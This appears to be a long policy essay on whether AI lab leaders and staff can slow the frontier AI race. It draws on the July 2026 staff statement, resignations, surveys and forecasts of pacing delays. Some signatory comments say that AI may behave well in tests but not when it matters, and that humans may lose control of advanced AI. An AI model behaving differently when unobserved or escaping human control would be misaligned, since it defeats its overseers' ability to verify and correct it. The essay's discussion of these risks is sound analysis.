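Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree more about incentives than about ability. Zuckerberg claims that Meta can make its own models safe at a pace it chooses, but even if it can, Meta would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else's model. He thinks a lab can take the time it needs without suffering much for it, while Amodei thinks a lab that waits will lose out to its commercial rivals. Liability supports Zuckerberg's view for ordinary harms, such as those from a faulty product, but it is a weaker deterrent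 to extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

Huang wants each company to hold back a product until it is confident the market would appreciate it, and he sees no conflict between innovation and safety. Nvidia mainly supplies chips to the labs, so he is not strictly an insider. A slowdown might reduce demand for those chips, so he also has a commercial reason to reject one.

Zuckerberg is more optimistic about AI than several of his peers and also claims more control over it. This fits the usual finding in risk research that people who feel in control see less danger. But his optimism could instead explain his sense of control, because someone who sees little danger sees no need for companies to coordinate and will naturally think one company's precautions are enough.

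Some doubts about control would apply even if only one company were building AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity was "already an immense challenge". He worried that treating models such as Anthropic's Claude as if they were people would make it worse.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei's November 2026 essay contains some of the strongest evidence against premise 3. In it, he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. He had founded Anthropic on the theory that one careful company could reduce the total risk from AI, including from its competitors' models.

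He calls the process a "Race to the Top". It does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and tries to make the practice attractive to others, in several ways:

- It publishes safety techniques, which other companies can copy.
- Its practices attract talented staff, whom competitors also want.
- It publishes analyses of risk, which help the public and governments to oversee the whole industry.

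Amodei wrote that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compared the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to negotiate an agreement.

Influence of this kind is separate from individual control and can matter much more. In the earlier example of four equal developers, one that becomes careful alone lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 0.75 percentage points. The reduction grows to about 2 points if one rival follows its example, and to 15 if all three do.

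Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has committed to admitting outside evaluators. However, OpenAI was under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face attack and might have done so without Anthropic's example. Amodei's evidence about recruitment is his own recollection, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves its competitors.

Rivals are also more likely to copy practices that require small sacrifices than large ones. A company that publishes a risk report or admits evaluators gives up some money and secrecy, but one that slows down may lose its lead. Amodei had noticed a similar limit in his ChinaTalk interview, where he said that companies had voluntarily adopted policies for managing risk as their models grew stronger, but differed in how well they complied. He thought the threat of legislation often helped get others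 to behave. In November he proposed laws that would limit the speed of AI progress, which suggests that he does not expect example alone to slow the industry.

Amodei acknowledged a more basic difficulty with the strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but it also accelerates the field by staying in the lead. Judging whether Anthropic has lowered the total risk would require comparing the good practices it has spread with the extra speed it has caused. Amodei believes that its record vindicates the strategy, though he admits many mistakes.

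Amodei also claimed complete control over whether Anthropic keeps building AI, writing that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The argument of his January essay implies that others would then build the technology nearly as fast. He can therefore feel fully in charge of whether Anthropic takes part and still doubt that its leaving would make anyone safer.

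### Belief, excuse or strategy

Lab leaders may not believe what they say about control. A chief executive who says that nobody can stop AI gives himself an excuse for building it, and one who says that companies can slow down only together gives governments a reason to restrict his rivals.

Lab leaders may sincerely believe that AI is inevitable, and they may be right, but the belief is so convenient that reading it as an excuse has some force. Altman moved in two sentences from the claim that AI would happen anyway to the conclusion that someone other than Google should build it first. Amodei has written that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. If so, nobody bears much responsibility for its existence, and a founder can see his own company as better than whichever one would otherwise have taken its place.

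Private statements help separate belief from public relations. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence of his beliefs than a speech would be, because he wrote it to one person before OpenAI existed and apparently did not expect anyone else to read it. It is still imperfect evidence, since he was trying to interest a wealthy man in a project and AI's inevitability was part of the pitch. Musk's private distress about DeepMind likewise suggests that his fear of a rival's victory was more than a public pose.

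Another private email shows Altman and Musk timing a public call for limits to suit their own project. In June 2015 they discussed a letter calling for regulation. Altman advised releasing it only after their new AI lab was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk agreed, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The call may still have been sincere, since Altman had already told Musk privately that the lab would "aggressively support all regulation".

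On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape public rules to serve their own interests. For example, a leading lab might support expensive safety tests that a small competitor could not afford, or a limit on the pace of development that stopped anyone from overtaking it.

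Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which shows why people suspect cynical motives. A cynical company would want that, but so would a sincere one that feared losing its influence to less careful competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot infer a company's motive from its request for rules that bind everyone.

Sacks's test does not distinguish sincere leaders from insincere ones very well either. If a leader slowed down alone, that would be good evidence that he sincerely feared catastrophe. But a sincere leader may still do better by racing if his rival will race whatever happens, so his failure to slow down alone would not be a sign of bad faith.

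Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this drew accusations of hype, doomerism or regulatory capture. He has also pointed out that two state AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to Anthropic but exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a fair answer to the charge that such laws are meant to crush startups. It does not rule out an advantage for Anthropic over large competitors, and a limit on the pace of progress could favour the current leaders even if it exempted every small company.

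Actions that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence than words. Musk sacrificed almost nothing by signing the call for a pause in 2023, since he expected nobody to agree to it, and the messages of 12 September required little more sacrifice. Speaking out can even be profitable. Amodei wrote in January that many people had warned him against criticising government policy, but that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold during the year in which it did so.

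Leaders have also taken steps that look expensive. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack. Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Martin noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for listings that would value them at more than a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Delaying a listing may cost OpenAI's investors money, but it does not by itself slow research. A company can also have financial reasons for waiting. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and in November he announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

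Sacrifices like these make it more credible that leaders are worried and less credible that they feel powerless. A chief executive who was certain that slowing down on his own would achieve nothing would have little reason to do it, unless he was protecting his conscience or his reputation. Amodei's unilateral steps make most sense if he thinks others may follow. The leaders' doubts about stopping AI altogether are easier to take at face value, because Altman expressed them in private before he had an AI company to defend, and Amodei was still expressing them in November 2026, after he began calling for a slower pace.

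## What staff say, and what surveys have measured

Employees have less power than chief executives, so premise 3, that race pressure leaves insiders feeling they have little control, should fit them better. Many write that no company will slow down by itself, or that it would not help if one did. But the same people often think that companies or governments could slow down together. It is hard to say how common these views are, because neither a Pew survey of AI experts nor a recent set of interviews with AI researchers covered how much influence lab staff think they have.

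### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs warned in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that if AI takes over AI research, capabilities might advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

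The signatories wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This suggests that each has little control individually, but a company under pressure can still slow down if it accepts the consequences. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised their argument as saying that no company or country can slow things down alone, which goes further than their text. The signatories also wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace all the leading developers at once. On this view, collective control is low today, but governments could increase it.

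The number of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* grew quickly and then almost levelled off. It was 1,171 on 29 July, 1,324 in early August according to the programmer Simon Willison, and 1,386 by 19 September. At most 62 people signed after Willison's count, although Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's essay on pacing both came in that period. The organisers may have stopped looking for signatures, so the slow growth does not show that support had run out.

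### Who signed

The signatories were a small minority of staff. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July by each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
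| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The Google figure is the least certain because some of its signatories work on cloud services or hardware, so the right comparison may be with a larger group than the 10,219. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people in 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The 199 signatories are about 0.1% of that workforce.

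These percentages do not measure how many employees agree with the statement, because some may never have seen it and others may have agreed but disliked signing petitions. Senior people were also more likely to sign, as thezvi noted. The list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, who have far more say over their companies than a typical engineer.

Employers' attitudes probably mattered too. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, Amodei signed it, and OpenAI had helped to word it. A February 2026 letter pressing for limits on military AI had more than 160 signatures from Google staff and more than 40 from OpenAI staff when Axios reported on it. The July statement drew 191 from Google and 330 from OpenAI on its first day, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on GitHub. OpenAI's staff may have cared more about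 the pace of AI than about its military uses, but they also risked less by signing something their managers supported. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

The signatories did not all want the same thing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed the letter, wrote in September that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent. Both may be right, since someone can want to slow down without wanting to stop, and each man was describing the people he knew.

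The statement also gives no probability of catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that its opening sentence glossed over a dispute between experts who put the danger at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. People with very different estimates could sign, so the number of signatories doesn't show whether those who feel least in control give the highest estimates.

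### What the signatories wrote

Seventy signatories had left comments on the site by the end of the first day, and akrolsmir preserved them in full. The comments describe several kinds of control.

| Kind of control | Signatory | View |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Xerxes Dotiwalla, Google | Researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will continue to when it matters |
| Technical | Zachary Kenton, Google | Overseeing advanced AI is a tractable problem, given more research and time |
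| Individual | Leo Gao, OpenAI | "No individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" |
| Individual | Dawn Song, Meta | No single lab or country can pace a frontier that the others are racing towards |
| Collective, among companies | John Schulman, Thinking Machines | Labs should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government is involved |
| Collective, among companies | Alex Zhao, OpenAI | American labs could coordinate, perhaps easily, but an arms race with China is a much larger threat |
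| Collective, among states | Ullas Gargi, Meta | The treaty that protected the ozone layer is a model for AI |
| Collective, among states | David Clyde, OpenAI | The world may not negotiate a slowdown fast enough |

Gao and Song both doubt that one actor will solve the problem, Gao because an actor may be unwilling and Song because it may be unable. If companies can slow the race but won't go first, a credible promise from their rivals might be enough to change their minds. A company's good intentions matter much less if slowing down alone achieves nothing.

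Schulman attributed more control to the companies than most of the others did. He signed partly to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows the others also see a need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people across the labs, and in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. Both comments fit the stag hunt model. An OpenAI employee who posts as @viemccoy was less hopeful about the companies and praised the letter for asking the government to do what labs could not do on their own.

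The statement may have made people feel that they have more collective control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, revised his probabilities for how the world will handle advanced AI, largely in response to the statement but also because of other evidence from the previous two months or so. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, though Kokotajlo called his numbers guesses.

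By a rough count, 20 of the 70 commenters described a race or competitive pressure. About half called for coordination or joint action, and about ten doubted that developers could keep advanced AI under control or would have enough time to learn how. These groups overlap. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote both that competition leads labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks and that AI has no off switch.

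About 50 commenters did not mention competition, although the statement they had just signed did. Some were alarmed for reasons that would remain even if their company had no rivals. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build something smarter than people when nobody knows how to keep it under human control, though she thought the lack of international rules made this worse. Others were not very alarmed. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

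Hardly anyone wrote about their own influence, but Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, did. He blamed a competitive system that rewards capabilities over safety, but insisted that "every individual has an impact". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to the race, which would make Google partly responsible for the pressure it faces. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, in a post that thezvi quotes, wrote that he used to wish large improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". A researcher could reasonably feel this way if he expected someone else to find any improvement he didn't pursue.

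### Steven Adler and Jacob Coxon

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years and announced his departure on 27 January 2025. He wrote that the industry seemed "stuck in a really bad equilibrium" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He argued that even if one lab wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. He also wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment and that racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time.

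Adler's account closely matches premise 3 and is also an example of race pressure reducing technical control. But he did not think the race was beyond anyone's control. He hoped labs would be candid about the safety regulations needed to stop it.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

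Only Coxon's description of Anthropic supports premise 3, since he accused OpenAI's staff of too little concern and did not say they felt powerless. Even the belief he described at Anthropic implies some sense of control, because someone who thinks the world will be safer if Anthropic wins must think Anthropic can affect the outcome by winning, even if it can do little to stop the race.

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. "It's happening anyway" is a reason to carry on only if nobody can change how AI arrives. Even if someone will build superintelligence without her help, a researcher may still be able to influence when they build it and what precautions they take. The hypothetical engineer cannot lower her 16% estimate by quietly resigning, but she could by helping to persuade the companies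 to slow down together.

He also thought that insiders sometimes exaggerate the pressure on them. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

Coxon was among the first to sign the July statement, six weeks before he resigned, and despite his warnings he remained optimistic that the leading companies and governments could coordinate to slow or constrain the race, CTech reported. He called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" that could make agreements between American labs more realistic, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*. He seems to have felt that he had little control as an employee but that the industry collectively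 had a good deal.

### Resigning and staying

A resignation can mean that someone has given up on influencing a company, or that they hope to influence it from outside. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 after a long disagreement with its leaders over priorities. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His lack of influence inside OpenAI does not show that he felt powerless over AI as a whole. He went on to work on AI at Anthropic, and he signed the July statement.

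Coxon tried to exert control by leaving. He gave up the Anthropic shares he would have received two months later, though he kept his stake in OpenAI, and he gave interviews to news organisations. His post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). His actions suggest that he thought the outcome could be changed, but people also resign on principle, whatever they expect it to achieve.

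Forlini objected that Coxon named no project to shut down and proposed no legislation, which left the public and regulators with nothing specific to act on. But she credited him with making it easier for other researchers to speak.

Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said but stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* contrasts his decision with Hubinger's. Both men thought that AI might kill everyone, but only Coxon concluded that he should stop working on it. Marks said he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. He therefore sees his technical work as giving him at least some control, though he also believes that companies keep developing AI because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals.

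Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned about extinction. If he is right, this is some evidence against the low-control explanation, because senior staff have more influence over their company and should feel less helpless. But they might also see more clearly what their company cannot change, or know more about how unreleased models behave. Marks gave no figures, and people worried about AI may be more likely to seek senior positions at a company such as Anthropic.

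Staff may also have more power together than alone. In November 2023, about 90% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he returned within days. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers have unusual power because so few people can do their jobs. It cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. But it acknowledges that a single employee probably cannot stop a release, and that others replace those who resign.

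The 2023 letter shows that OpenAI's staff could act together when they agreed on what they wanted. But they were defending a chief executive who wanted to build AGI, and keeping him did not set the company back against its rivals, so the letter does not show that staff could slow the race. Only about 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the July statement, although signing it required much less of them.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

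For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could help build better AI. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. The others worked at universities, nonprofits and other companies. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said this automation would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they feared it would outpace people's ability to understand or control AI. They raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety as a risk in itself in only three interviews. Competition was apparently not the main reason for their concern, though the totals combine lab staff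 with academics, who were more sceptical of rapid change.

The researchers mentioned competition more often when they predicted what companies would do. In 12 interviews, they expected a lab to keep AI that automates research to itself, because selling it would help rivals catch up. In 10, they thought financial pressure would push labs to release it. One startup founder said holding a model back is expensive and labs must raise "another $20 billion every year". These predictions conflict, but in both, companies do what competition rewards. Researchers in six interviews thought companies had more choice, and that a company's culture and business model would also affect its decision.

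Participants in three interviews thought that knowledge would inevitably spread. They doubted that a lab could keep its advantage even if it worked in secret, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and other researchers make the same discoveries. This belief is narrower than the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, but it would still discourage a lab from holding back, since its rivals might soon have whatever it had decided not to use.

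The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI developer crossed them. One lab researcher said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A former lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another lab researcher thought fixed limits would soon look silly and wanted rules that could adapt. That researcher still thought companies were within the government's reach, and expected that if a lab hoarded an AI system, "the FBI would raid them". Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, such as requiring labs to report how far they had automated their research.

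One participant, a professor from China, said that companies there were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money from AI. If this was accurate, some American insiders may have overestimated how hard their Chinese rivals were racing, as Coxon suspected. This is one person's impression from 2025.

The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold a given view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. Field identified the themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted them the same way. The interviews also took place almost a year before the Hugging Face attack and the July statement.

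None of the 14 main questions concerned the participants' own influence or their employers'. The closest was about how "we" could reduce the risks and how effective the measures would be. A researcher might answer that mandatory reporting would work very well and still think she could do nothing to bring it about.

### Control over AI in one's own life

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Pew Research Center asked AI experts and US adults how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives.

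| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit of control | 23% | 14% |
| Little or no control | 46% | 59% |
| Would like more control | 57% | 55% |
| Comfortable with the control they have | 38% | 19% |

The 46% is the share of experts who reported little control over the use of AI in their own lives, which is different from feeling powerless over how AI develops. The hypothetical engineer might tell Pew that she has little control because she can't stop her bank from using AI to assess her mortgage application, even if she could halt the most dangerous project at her company. A retired teacher who has never used a chatbot and avoids services that rely on AI might report a great deal of control, although he could do nothing about a catastrophe.

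Pew's control question, like the one in the older psychometric studies, is about protecting oneself. Opting out of a service can protect people from some of AI's effects, but not from extinction.

The experts included people at universities and at private companies in general, and were not a sample of lab staff. Of those at universities, 47% reported little or no control over AI in daily life, as did 46% of those at private companies. This suggests that working in industry does not give experts a greater sense of that control, but it doesn't show whether the small number who work at frontier labs feel able to influence the race.

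### The question that is missing

In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan's report on Coxon. The figure was 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of advanced AI. The more specific question covers fewer ways for things to go wrong, so its probability should not be higher. Small differences in wording evidently affect the answers. These results are estimates of danger from researchers in general, and Pew's results concern a different kind of control.

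Neither Pew nor Field and his colleagues measured what premise 3 is about, and the signatories' comments cannot stand in for a survey. A direct test would put several questions to the same lab employees:

- How likely is AI to cause human extinction or comparable harm?
- How much would that probability change if your company alone slowed down?
- How much would it change if all the frontier labs slowed down, with and without their Chinese competitors?
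- How likely are they to do so?
- Given enough time, how well could your company make its most capable models behave as intended?

The answers would separate people who think nobody can slow AI down from those who think the companies could but won't. They would also show whether employees who doubt their company's technical control give high catastrophe estimates regardless of competition. The researchers would need to choose employees at random and guarantee their anonymity, since almost a quarter of the first people to sign a statement in July withheld their names, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it.

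## Whether insiders have as little control as they say

Insiders who say that one company can do little by slowing down alone seem to be about right, since forecasters expect Anthropic's voluntary delays to postpone dangerous AI by days or weeks. But the claim that nobody can slow AI down is probably wrong. The American companies together could hold back for perhaps a year before a Chinese rival caught up, although no agreement yet requires them to. If an insider's sense of powerlessness is accurate, it is no reason to discount their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

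### Anthropic's delays and their likely effect

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment, security and similar work. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

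Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. It hopes to weaken the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would begin with waits of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of a waiting period with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner. During a waiting period, researchers have to use an older AI model, but it is only slightly worse, so they lose only a little speed. The wait recurs with every new AI model, though, and each late model makes the next one later, so the total delay can exceed a single wait.

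Postponing one pretraining run has much less effect, because it happens once and other research continues. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. His estimate is consistent with Amodei's remark that research will recover only part of the delay, because Amodei was describing when Anthropic's next model will be ready.

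*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines the paper's two figures for superintelligence with Lifland's medians for the other milestones.

| Measure | Adopted by or proposed for | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
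| 14-day wait | Anthropic | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Frontier companies, by law | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Frontier companies, by law | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
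| 60-day wait | Frontier companies, by law | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The estimates agree well, but both come from one model, so they are not independent. They also hold only if companies keep waiting while AI takes over AI research. Lifland reached the 60 to 90 days by assuming that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he called generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

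The figures are safest to read as delays to a developer that follows the rule, which may be longer than the delay to the world if other companies don't wait. Suppose Anthropic would have automated AI research on 1 July and its closest rival on 6 July. If Anthropic alone waits and loses two weeks, the rival gets there first and the world gains five days. A law that delayed both companies by two weeks would give the world the full two weeks. For the steps Anthropic has taken alone, the figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the world's delay than to a forecast of it, unless its rivals copy those steps.

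Changing the model's assumptions can matter more than any of these delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's work by assuming that AI improves slowly at one hard-to-measure skill, judging whether a research result has real value. In this version, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029, rather than in June 2027 under the original assumption. That 20-month difference is several times the effect of a 90-day wait.

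Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock concluded that his waiting periods would not add that much time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimated that a stricter measure, limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027, would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. In their illustration of current practice, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research.

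The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic should do much more whatever its competitors do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculated that the 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if six generations of models remain before humans lose control and all progress stops during each wait. He argued that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. His argument is about duty, so it would apply even to a company that could gain only a few days.

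### Other effects of acting alone

A company can lower the risk from AI without changing when new capabilities arrive. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled moving computing power from customers to safety research while leaving capabilities research unchanged. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less pessimistic starting assumption. A regulator sets the limits in Gan's model, and one company among several would presumably achieve less. But the result suggests that the engineers Anthropic is moving to safety work could matter more than the six weeks.

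Slowing down may also be less expensive than insiders fear. Amodei complained in 2025 that trillions of dollars of capital stood in the way of even slight restraint, yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after he announced the delay of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the delay may not explain the rise.

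Earlier delays did little to slow other developers. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the public race that Anthropic's delay might have postponed, and Claude did not come out until March 2023.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. The decision shows that a lab under race pressure can refuse to release a model it considers unsafe, but it did not visibly slow the industry. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and two more capable models on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

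Caution of this kind might even save time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, which nobody has shown, a company could slow down without falling as far behind as the simple race models imply.

### Safety policies that mention competitors

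Companies have adopted rules that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. If companies trusted each other to keep such promises, the leader would have more room to be careful.

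Later policies give companies flexibility because of their competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

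Clauses like these can spread carelessness, since one company's lower standards give others a reason to lower theirs. They also show that insiders' sense of limited control affects what companies promise. But Anthropic delayed its next training run nine months after weakening its commitment to pause, which shows that it could still stop when it was no longer obliged to.

### Practices and ideas that spread

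Anthropic has had more success spreading practices that do not slow a company down. By the end of November it was working with the outside evaluators it had promised to let in, and Amodei wrote that the White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his theory that rivals copy good practices, though the attack on Hugging Face is another possible cause.

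The idea for the waiting period came from outside the labs. In early August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. On 11 November *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a minimum testing period before any internal use, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, was also arguing for limits on internal use that month, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). Anthropic adopted its own version on 30 November, four months after the August proposal, with a waiting period about a twentieth of the nine months originally suggested.

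Copying can make the race worse as well as safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He points out that Amodei himself thinks the strategy would still partly work from second place. Mowshowitz also doubts some of the evidence about recruitment, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may falsely name a safety practice as their reason for joining.

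### What employees achieved

Employees can influence their company's pace when its leaders already agree with them. Anthropic temporarily changed its pace around the start of September, five weeks after the staff statement on pacing. In its announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), the company mentioned that senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for coordination, and promised to say more in the coming weeks. Amodei published his plan ten days after Fortune's report.

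The timing suggests that the statement helped. It does not show that staff forced the company to act, since Amodei had signed the statement himself and gave other reasons for his plan. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventative controls.

Other employees had left by then or left soon afterwards. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic may have been responding to critics inside and outside the company, to its own tests, or to both. An employee who helps bring about a six-week delay has some influence, but by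 Lifland's estimate she gains the world a few days.

### The accord, the hotline and antitrust law

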